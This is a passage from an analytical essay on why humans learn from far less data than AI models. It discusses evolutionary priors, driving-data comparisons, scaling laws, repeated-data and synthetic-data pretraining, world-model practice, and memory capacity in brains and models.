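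EMPA also learns by a different method from DDQN, and its language for describing games was not enough without a method that used it well. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, or removed the shortcuts that guide its planning, it failed about as many games as DDQN did.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about what the result implies. One thought it was no evidence about deep learning, since EMPA isn't a deep learning system. Another replied that if a well-known kind of learning matches people once it has the right assumptions, human efficiency may not depend on an exotic algorithm. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how a machine could acquire such assumptions for the whole world without a programmer writing them in. A method for doing that might be what is missing.

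### What evolution could supply

People might get some of their assumptions from evolution. On this view, the trillions of tokens in pretraining make up for hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and it is unfair to compare them only with what a person takes in after birth.

Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. His figure overestimates the genome's capacity. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel puts the number of connections (synapses) in the brain at 100 trillion. Even if none of the genome were needed for the rest of the body, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

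Humans therefore can't have inherited a trained network in which every connection has its own tuned strength. They could still have inherited useful knowledge, since a few rules can produce a large regular structure, just as a short computer program can draw an elaborate pattern. The expectation that objects hold together as they move might take few bits to specify and still save a child a lot of learning.

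If evolution didn't supply the parameters, it may have supplied the network's design, the rule for how experience changes the network, or the goals that guide its learning. Some researchers are trying to imitate a built-in design by creating vision systems that assume from the start that objects are bounded by surfaces and that nearer objects hide farther ones. Such systems should need less training.

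The learning rule is harder to assess, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does something else. The LessWrong essay discounts this difference as an explanation because the biologically realistic alternatives researchers have proposed don't beat backpropagation on current AI tasks, but that evidence covers only the rules proposed so far.

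Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks a learner's goals have been neglected. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he noted that AI developers usually train a network on one mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution built many specific objectives for different parts of the brain and different stages of development, which together would amount to a curriculum. These objectives would fit in a small genome, because a reward function (a rule that scores what happens as good or bad) can be a single line of code, and even a thousand would take little space.

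Evolution could not foresee most of what people now care about. Marblestone borrows Byrnes's answer to this difficulty. Suppose a baby automatically flinches when something small and dark moves quickly towards it. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever else is going on, including concepts the child has picked up since birth. Eventually the word *spider* alone sets off some of the same reaction, so the genome has to specify the flinch and the predictor but not the word.

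Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. Researchers found many more specialized types in the older regions, which he thinks generate rewards, than in the cortex, where he thinks most learning happens. One would expect this if the genome describes many particular drives and one fairly uniform learning system. But he acknowledges that the surveys don't show what the specialized cells do or how they connect.

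The mechanism comes from Byrnes, but he seems to doubt that reward functions explain much of the gap in sample efficiency. According to the LessWrong essay, he attributes most of the gap to an undiscovered form of model-based RL, in which a learner plans with a learned model of the world.

Dubey and colleagues' small game offers a modest test of one such drive, curiosity. A standard RL agent rewarded only for finishing the game did not come close in 10 million steps. An agent also rewarded for reaching situations it couldn't predict finished in 4 million, which was still over a thousand times as many actions as a person needed. A richer set of drives might help more, but nobody has built one to test this.

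### Learning to drive

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The LessWrong essay gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla owners using the company's supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million and 330 million hours. How the two compare depends on whether the teenager's earlier life counts:

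| What counts for the teenager | Waymo's hours are greater by | Tesla's hours are greater by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 times | 17 million times |
| 16 years of waking life, about 93,000 hours | 70 times | 3,600 times |

Patel claims that the difference is at least a thousand-fold to ten-thousand-fold even with the 16 years included. On these assumptions, his claim holds for Tesla but not for Waymo's road miles, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The companies' cars have probably driven more miles than were needed for training, since much of the data from an uneventful commute is probably useless. A company that removes the driver also has to make serious mistakes extremely rare, a much higher standard than that met by a teenager with 20 hours of practice, who is still a poor driver.

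According to the prior-knowledge reply, learning to drive takes far longer than the 20 or 30 hours of lessons. A teenager has already spent well over a decade learning to judge distances, predict what pedestrians will do and understand signs, and the lessons fine-tune those skills. Engineers also designed roads for people with this background.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a few dozen hours of lessons with Waymo's entire training data, but he argues that a fair comparison would still favor the brain. In his version, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would surely have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo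 and Tesla have done.

The essay's author concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but argues that the approach would be hard even with the right algorithm because it would take a great deal of computation. The author also gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that is right, the system would need much more driving practice than a teenager but far less lifetime data, because the teenager's data includes a childhood. This estimate is only a guess, and such a system would not meet Byrnes's challenge, which was to turn general experience into driving ability with 30 hours of practice.

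The essay suggests another reason the companies need so much data, which is that the model has to be small enough to run on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer because the rest of the driving software also needs memory. The essay estimates that the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. Synapses and parameters aren't equivalent, but larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a small model may need more driving data to compensate for its size.

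This explains well why the cars on the road need so much data, but it is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because his experiment could use a model too large to run in a car. Researchers could run the model in a data center and let it steer a car by radio on a closed track, or have it drive in a simulator. Nobody has shown such a result, perhaps because the algorithm doesn't exist or because the attempt would cost more than anyone has wanted to spend. Byrnes rejects the second explanation, but the lack of a demonstration doesn't show which is correct.

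### Adding one more skill

Patel says hundreds of experts are behind each professional skill a model learns. This counts against the idea that pretraining merely makes up for evolution, because if it did, a pretrained model should learn each additional skill about as easily as an educated person does. The objection doesn't depend on comparisons involving cars or childhoods. He says robots show the same pattern. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

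But Patel cites no study that measures how many examples a pretrained model needs. He infers the number from what companies buy, and they may buy more than a model needs to become competent, because their product has to work for millions of customers with slightly different requests.

In-context learning is also evidence against the general claim that models need many examples. A frontier model will often use a new notation correctly after seeing it once. It can write code that uses unfamiliar software after reading the documentation, or learn a programming project's conventions within a session.

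Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared people and pretrained models by giving them the same things to learn. They invented rankings of five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by how good they were at chess, so everyone knew who the five people were but nobody could already know the rankings. The learners saw only statements about neighbors in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Presley" or "Lincoln is worse than Presley", and had to judge each one true or false. Each ranking produced eight such statements, and the same name always came first in a given pair.

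The researchers tested 72 people and three open models with 67 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the items and tested in-context learning in a separate experiment. People needed about 10 repetitions of the items to pass 90% accuracy, compared with 35 for fine-tuning and no more than two for in-context learning.

For this task, fine-tuning took only 3.5 times as many repetitions as a person did, far less than the ten-thousand-fold gap in lifetime data. The ratio depends on settings such as how much each example changes the parameters. Still, the result matches the prediction of the prior-knowledge argument that most of the difference in speed disappears when both learners know a lot beforehand.

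People and models differed more when Han and McClelland tested how well they could apply what they had learned. The test had 40 items, including reversed statements ("Presley is better than Lincoln") and comparisons between people who weren't neighbors in the ranking. Human participants averaged 86% to 90%, depending on whether the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect. Fine-tuned models averaged 73% to 79%. They got all or nearly all of the statements they had trained on right, but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Models that learned in context did better than fine-tuned models but worse than people. The human averages exclude 18 of the 72 participants, who hadn't learned the original items well enough, so they somewhat overstate how well people did.

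People seem to have done well by reorganizing the material. Of the 54 who remained, 37 said they relied on a ranking of all five names during the test, although nobody had told them to make one. These 37 scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. When the researchers gave one of the models, Llama 3.1, the full ranking in its input, it was nearly perfect too. It could reason from a ranking but had not built one, even when it was allowed to write out its reasoning first. These models date from 2024, and newer ones, with much more training in step-by-step reasoning, may well build the ranking unprompted.

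This failure could help explain why developers need so many examples per skill. A ranking of $n$ people gives $2(n-1)$ statements about neighbors, but $2n(n-1)$ possible questions. Someone who builds the ranking from those statements can answer every question, while a learner that had to see each question would need $n$ times as many examples. Fine-tuned models aren't quite that limited, since they did better than chance on many comparisons between people who weren't neighbors. But if professional skills have a similar structure, a learner that doesn't reorganize what it sees could fall further behind as the skill gets larger, however much it knew at the start.

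## Spending compute and model size to save data

People who built a ranking out of eight statements did extra mental work and learned more from the same material. More generally, part of the human advantage in sample efficiency might come from the brain doing more computation on each thing it hears or sees. If so, developers could close some of the gap by making models compute more per example, without new data and perhaps without a new kind of algorithm.

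### Compute in brains and models

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough for a computer to do what a brain does, given the right software. Estimates based on the signals passing between neurons range from about $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, and Carlsmith gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$.

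Eighteen years is about $5.7\times10^{8}$ seconds, including sleep, so at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a brain performs roughly $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP by age 18. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | FLOP by age 18 | GPT-4's training, relative to this | Grok 4's training, relative to this |
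|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $6\times10^{21}$ | 3,500 times | 88,000 times |
| $10^{15}$ | $6\times10^{23}$ | 35 times | 880 times |
| $10^{17}$ | $6\times10^{25}$ | a third | 9 times |

So a brain probably uses less total computation than a frontier model, as well as less text. But it takes in so few words that it can use far more computation on each one. If a person hears or reads 200 million words by age 18, the middle estimate of the brain's computation comes to about $3\times10^{15}$ FLOP per word.

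Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to calculate how to correct the parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this rule with exact counts for six models and found it accurate to within about 10%. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes $6\times10^{12}$ FLOP per token, or about $8\times10^{12}$ per word. By this estimate, the brain uses about 350 times as much per word.

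That ratio counts all of the brain's computation toward language, including what it uses for seeing, walking and keeping the body alive. If only a hundredth of the brain's activity helped it learn from words, the ratio would fall to about 3.5. Carlsmith also estimated how much computation would be enough to imitate a brain, which may differ a lot from what neurons do, since they don't perform arithmetic as a chip does. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so they need less compute per word than their size suggests.

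Still, if the middle estimate is about right, AI companies already have enough compute to give a child's share of text as much processing as a brain does. GPT-4's training would have used as much compute as 35 childhoods. With one childhood's compute and 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens, a developer could train a model with 350 trillion parameters on the text once, or a model with a trillion parameters on it about 350 times. Neither would work very well with ordinary training methods.

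### How much data a bigger model saves

Larger models learn more from the same text, so one might hope that a model the size of a brain would need only as much data as a brain. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and the biggest current models at about 5 trillion parameters, which would make the brain about 20 times their size.

The best-known formula for answering this comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 language models. People often call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test it:

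$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
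- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size. $A$ sets how large this penalty is and $\alpha$ how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited data, with $B$ and $\beta$ playing the same roles.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28, so doubling the data would remove about 18% of the data penalty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly with these values. The original team had rounded $\beta$ too coarsely, and their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are 0.348 for $\alpha$ and 0.366 for $\beta$.

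With this formula we can work out how much data unlimited size would save. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, which is about $6ND$, and divides it between size and data to get the lowest loss. At the best division, a 1% larger model with 1% less data does no better and no worse, which requires

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and the two together come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can afford a data penalty as big as that whole sum. If it reaches the same loss with $D'$ tokens, then

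$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This factor is about 8.5 with the published exponents and 7.1 with the corrected ones, regardless of the model's original size. A model the size of the brain would save less data. Multiplying the parameters of a compute-optimal model by 30 would cut the data it needs by a factor of 4.5. That is roughly the increase from 5 trillion parameters to 150 trillion, the number of synapses in the brain according to higher estimates.

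In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the limit to 10. With that limit, size can't explain a gap of thousands-fold or more, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. I think this argument shows that developers can't match people just by scaling up current models.

It is less decisive against other explanations, partly because the factor of 7 or 8 applies to a model with the best balance of size and data, and many models are much smaller than that. Small models are cheaper to run, so companies often train them on far more text than would be optimal. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 90 billion tokens, a 165-fold saving. Some of the most extreme data ratios between models and people therefore reflect a decision to save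 on running costs. But 90 billion tokens is still over 300 times what a person takes in.

The formula might also be wrong. It adds the two penalties, but *Skaling* (2026) reports that a version in which size and data interact better predicts the losses of models outside the fitted range. An interacting version might not help Patel's opponents, because in the one that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, the same derivation gives a saving of only $1+\beta/\alpha$, or about twofold.

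More seriously, the formula describes only one way of training. Each model went through its text about once, and the smallest amount of text was 5 billion tokens, nearly 20 times what an 18-year-old has taken in. We can't use the formula to predict what happens if a model reads the same text many times, if the developer takes steps to stop it from memorizing, or if it learns by another method. People might be on a different curve because their brains use an unknown algorithm, or because they do several known things that AI companies have had little reason to do.

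### Reading the same text again

So far AI companies have usually found it cheaper to add new text, but that may be changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

The obvious way to use spare compute is to train on the same data repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text improve a model nearly as much as the same quantity of new text. Further passes help less, and after about 40 they help little. With enough repetition, the model starts to overfit, memorizing its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else.

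Kim and colleagues studied how well a developer could train a model with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With ordinary training, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the loss rise. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, although a larger model should always do better under the Chinchilla formula.

They avoided this problem with much stronger weight decay, which continually pulls every parameter toward zero, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models once again did better than smaller ones. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Each model learns different features of the text, so the averaged predictions are better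 than any single model's.

An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard recipe would do with 3.75 times as much data. By extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, the researchers estimated that the limit is 5.17 times as much data. The standard recipe already repeated its data, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. The finished system doesn't have to be huge. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

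The saving appeared larger in a test on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% across three tests, while a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The ensemble used about 17.5 times less data, but the usual training was not well tuned. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text accounted for nearly four of the ten percentage points that the researchers gained over ordinary training on the same 4 billion tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also finds that smaller batches suit repeated data, probably because the noisier updates make memorizing harder.

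In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) have since taken repetition much further with 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child gets. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters in short cycles of two passes through the text. After each cycle, they saved a copy and raised the learning rate, which moved the network away from its current solution and made the next copy different. Each new copy learned from both the text and the probabilities the previous copy had assigned. At the end, they combined the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most on text none of them had trained on.

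After 960 passes in total, the combined system predicted text as well as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much data. We can't compare this result directly with the formula's limit of 7 or 8 because the baselines differ, but it shows that the formula doesn't limit what better training can achieve.

The network used about $10^{13}$ FLOP on each token of its text, still some 200 times less than the brain on the middle estimate. But the returns from more passes were already shrinking quickly. After 256 passes, the same method was already about 12 times as data efficient as the standard model, so nearly quadrupling the passes raised that figure by less than a tenth. The system also remained weak in absolute terms. It correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

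Using more compute can cut the data needed roughly tenfold, with methods that anyone can use today. That is more than many people would have guessed, but far less than a ten-thousandfold reduction.

### Making new data from old

A model learns little from reading a text for the fiftieth time. A developer could instead use the compute to make new training material from the old, so that the model doesn't keep reading the same sentences.

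Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, even when they share an idea, as a research paper and the program that implements it do. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead finds pairs of similar documents, trains a model to write one of each pair when given the other, and then uses that model to write new documents from the whole collection. The model seems to take the central idea of a document and write something different about it, and the new documents aren't just paraphrases.

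In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in total, with only 50 billion tokens of real text available. Training on a mixture of real and generated documents worked better than repeating the real ones 20 times. The mixture achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that a model got from 20 times as much real text. Each additional token is worth less than the one before, so getting 60% of the improvement would take less than 60% of the extra data. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to find the document pairs and write the new documents.

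Another option is to add reasoning to the text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) limited two 8-billion-parameter models to 10 billion tokens of documents and 40 billion tokens of training. One model read the documents four times. The other read them once, with generated explanations added. The first model's scores leveled off, while the second's kept improving, especially in mathematics. Whether this counts as learning more from the same data depends on where the explanations come from. If the model that writes them was trained on trillions of tokens, some of what it learned from those tokens gets into the explanations.

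In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues avoided that problem by using data with no human content. They filled a 12-by-12 grid with random digits and updated each cell based on its neighbors, using a rule set by a small random neural network. Each sequence followed a different rule, so a model had to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data before training them on any text.

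The models then learned text up to 1.6 times as fast, and their final perplexity was up to about 6% lower. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. These results suggested that models could acquire a general tendency to infer hidden rules before being trained on any language, somewhat as evolution might have prepared people. Such training would be an easy substitute for part of people's prior knowledge.

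The result has not held up well. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a gain of 5.4% with the original setup. They then changed the random numbers that the models started from. Models with and without the warm-up both improved, but those without it improved more, and the difference disappeared. With total compute held constant, spending some of it on synthetic warm-ups never beat spending all of it on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on them again worked better than adding a warm-up.

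Stern and colleagues did not train anything as large as Lee's 3-billion-parameter model, so they haven't directly refuted the largest result. But much of the benefit now seems more likely to come from a poorly chosen starting point for the ordinary models. In the one exception they found, a warm-up added as extra compute helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. Children get language in those smaller amounts, so some built-in preparation may be useful to a learner with very little data. The models also forgot the grid patterns once they began training on text, whereas a brain presumably would not lose its inherited structure.

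### Practising in imagination

Some AI systems learn a world model, a simulator that predicts what will follow from an action, and then practise inside it, much as a person might rehearse many times for one job interview. Each hour of real experience can support many hours of simulated practice.

The Dreamer systems use this approach. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the latest, Dreamer 4 (2025), to play the building game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It first learned to predict the video from the players' key presses and mouse movements, then improved its play by trial and error entirely inside these predictions. In the real game, it could find diamonds, which takes a long sequence of steps such as gathering wood, making tools and digging to the right depth. No earlier system had managed this from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 also did substantially better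 than an earlier system that learned to imitate players from 100 times as much data.

The simulator learned most of what it could about the effects of actions even though only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included key presses and mouse movements. Similarly, a child watching other people sees what happens but doesn't feel their muscles move. Still, most people need much less than 2,500 hours to find their first diamond.

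EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns a model of the game as it plays and uses it to try out sequences of actions before each move. It also goes back over old games, using its improved model to learn more from them. With about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, it achieved a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

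The average hides enormous differences between games:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It mostly won where quick reactions bring frequent rewards, and lost where the player has to explore a large space or wait a long time for any reward. So in games with frequent rewards, a known algorithm with no knowledge of the world can learn from as little play as a person does, or less. The losses are at least partly due to a lack of prior knowledge. People know that a detective should look for clues, so they have some idea of where to go in Private Eye, but a learned simulator can't help an agent practise something it has never come across.

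Byrnes doubts that such results reveal much about how people and machines differ. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played about 40 million games against itself. With later systems, nearly all of those games could take place inside a learned model, but Byrnes says he would still care about the total of 40 million. A person has to imagine a chess game in real time and usually stops paying attention to the outside world while doing so, so imagined games replace real experience instead of adding to it. Nobody has time to imagine 40 million of them. Byrnes agrees that these methods are useful to an engineer with plenty of compute and little data.

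The objection is strong where the simulated practice would take many human lifetimes. It would be weaker if the brain unconsciously simulated events much faster than they happen. One person suggested this in reply to Byrnes, who finds it implausible.

### A cheaper algorithm or a more expensive one

Byrnes and his critic on LessWrong both expect the missing piece to involve world models, but they disagree about how much compute it will need. Byrnes guesses that a machine as capable and as fast as a person will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even to learn everything from scratch. His critic thinks that training such a machine will take at least a thousand times the compute of today's best card, because most known ways of learning from less data use more compute.

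Carlsmith's figures don't rule out either view. A good gaming card performs very roughly $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. If the brain needs $10^{15}$, the card would take about 180 years to do the computing a brain does in an 18-year childhood, but if the brain needs only $10^{13}$, it would take less than two years.

Memory looks like a harder problem for Byrnes. Storing a single bit for each of 150 trillion synapses would take about 19 terabytes, or roughly 600 32-gigabyte cards. His guess can be right only if most of the detail in those synapses is unnecessary for intelligence. That could be true, since biological parts may be noisy and redundant, but it is a substantial assumption.

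Byrnes bases his case mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and says sample efficiency is a smaller part of it. He accepts that it would be consistent to think of the brain as a gigantic language model that learns from little data because of its size. But he rejects this explanation because the brain differs from such a model in so many other ways. For example, it never stops learning, and the wiring of the cortex looks nothing like the layers of a language model.

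The experiments with limited data partly support his critic. Ensembles, hundreds of passes over the data, generated documents and imagined practice all get more from each example by using more computation. Other changes, such as better starting values or smaller batches, need no extra computation, but their gains have been modest. The critic's argument, however, requires savings well beyond a factor of 10, and in the one case where researchers kept adding passes into the hundreds, the gains were leveling off. Nobody has shown how to reach human sample efficiency just by adding computation to known methods.

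A new learning method that reduced both data and compute by a large factor would support Byrnes's view. For instance, with 100 million tokens, it might beat Mandal and colleagues' 960-pass system, which used about $10^{21}$ FLOP, while using no more than the $10^{18}$ FLOP that a single pass takes. The machine in Byrnes's driving example, which learns to drive in 30 hours after a varied virtual childhood, would be even stronger evidence if it ran on a desktop computer.

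His critic's view would gain support if data efficiency kept rising steadily as developers used more compute on each example, through familiar methods such as larger models, replay and simulated practice. It would gain more support if a company built a world model broad enough for ordinary office work, and a system that practised inside it could learn a new job from a few days of real experience, with many times the compute of today's training runs.

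Byrnes claims that the right algorithm needs little compute. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but needed a whole data center would not immediately settle whether he is right, because later versions of an algorithm usually need less compute than the first. He would have been largely right about the algorithm if engineers then cut the compute a thousandfold within a few years, and his critic would have been right if it stayed high despite their efforts.

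## How people and models remember

The brain never stops learning, as Byrnes points out, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. This affects sample efficiency, because a learner that keeps an experience can use it many times without having to repeat it. Models do have several kinds of memory, some far larger or more exact than a person's, but very little passes from one kind to another.

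### The separate stores

Working memory holds a little information for immediate use, such as the partial results when someone multiplies 24 by 17 in their head. It typically has room for about seven items, or three or four visual objects, according to *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, often formed after a single exposure. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of recalling everything you did two days ago. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as what *parasol* means, and people often don't remember when they learned it.

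A language model has its parameters and its context window, the text it can take as input at once. It may also have access to outside notes or files.

| Store | Speed of writing | How long it lasts | How recall works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Immediate | Seconds, unless the person rehearses | The contents are already in mind |
| Episodic memory | Often one exposure | Minutes to a lifetime | A cue, such as a place or a question, brings back part of the event |
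| General knowledge | Usually many exposures | Years or decades | The meaning of a question brings it to mind |
| Context window | As fast as the model reads | Until the conversation ends or the window fills up | The network can look back at any token |
| Parameters | Many small training steps | Until later training overwrites it | The input has to resemble what training linked to the answer |
| Notes and files | As fast as software can save them | Until someone deletes them | Software finds the text and copies it into the context window |

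A large context window can hold an entire novel word for word. In that respect it is more like an extremely accurate but short-lived episodic memory than like working memory. People often compare it to working memory because both empty quickly.

A person's episodic memory is less exact but lasts much longer. The review *Visual memory* describes an experiment in which Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 magazine pictures over three days, for a few seconds each. A week later, they recognized the pictures more than 90% of the time. In another study, people recognized the yearbook photographs of nearly all their classmates 50 years after leaving high school.

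### How much fits in the parameters

To measure the capacity of a model's parameters, researchers have to separate memory from understanding. A model that correctly adds two numbers may have memorized that sum or learned how to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got around this by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to understand. Each string had 64 tokens, chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits of information. After training on $N$ strings, they calculated

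$$\text{bits memorized} = 704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(-\log_2 p(x_i)\right)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the trained model gives to string $x_i$. The sum is the number of bits someone would still need to write down all the strings with the model's help. If the model knows a string perfectly, that string adds nothing to the sum. If the model knows nothing about it, it adds all 704 bits.

As the number of strings increased, the total number of bits memorized rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for 36,000 strings. Models of 16 different shapes memorized between about 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits to store each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the additional precision wasn't used to memorize strings.

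Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so knowing one takes about 16 bits. Models trained from scratch on short biographies of these people could store about 2 bits per parameter, or one birth date for every eight parameters. The models could also use these facts to answer questions, so they had not merely memorized the sentences.

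However, a model had to encounter each fact 1,000 times during training, usually in different words, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. It fell another 20-fold when seven-eighths of the training text was useless, but only about twofold if a special token marked the useful text. A model can learn some facts from fewer exposures than it needs to reach its maximum capacity, but Standing's subjects saw each picture only once.

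*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The true range is probably wider. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test that used random labels and a different family of small models. All of these figures describe what training achieved, and a better training method might store more in each parameter.

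A model with a trillion parameters could store $2\times10^{12}$ bits, or 250 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. The 450-gigabyte figure, which is for random strings, assumes that a rule measured on models of up to 20 million parameters holds for one 50,000 times as large.

Even at the higher figure, the model could keep only about 2% of its training data, since 40 trillion tokens contain about $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits by the earlier estimate of about one bit per character. It has to find patterns that many documents share. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting text they hadn't seen. A tight limit on memory may therefore help a model generalize, while making it bad at remembering things it has seen once.

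### How much a person remembers

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. The estimate drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the participants took sensitive tests minutes or days later, often multiple-choice, and their scores were compared with those of people who hadn't seen the material. The difference, converted into bits and divided by the time spent studying, was about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that rate would add up to $2.9\times10^9$ bits if nobody forgot anything.

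Such a low rate seems hard to reconcile with recognizing 10,000 pictures. But suppose that a brain stored only a random code of $b$ bits for each picture, and that a new picture seemed familiar whenever its code matched a stored one. A person choosing between an old picture and a new one would have to guess if both seemed familiar, and so would be right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{-b}\right)^{10{,}000}$$

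To get 90% right, the person would need codes of about 15.5 bits each, and all 10,000 codes would fit in 20 kilobytes. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that the same model, applied to another picture experiment, gives 13.8 bits per item for adults.

The method may underestimate memory because it calculates the least information that could produce the score, and participants may have remembered much more about each picture than the test required. Merkle adds that Landauer's figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten and that it leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

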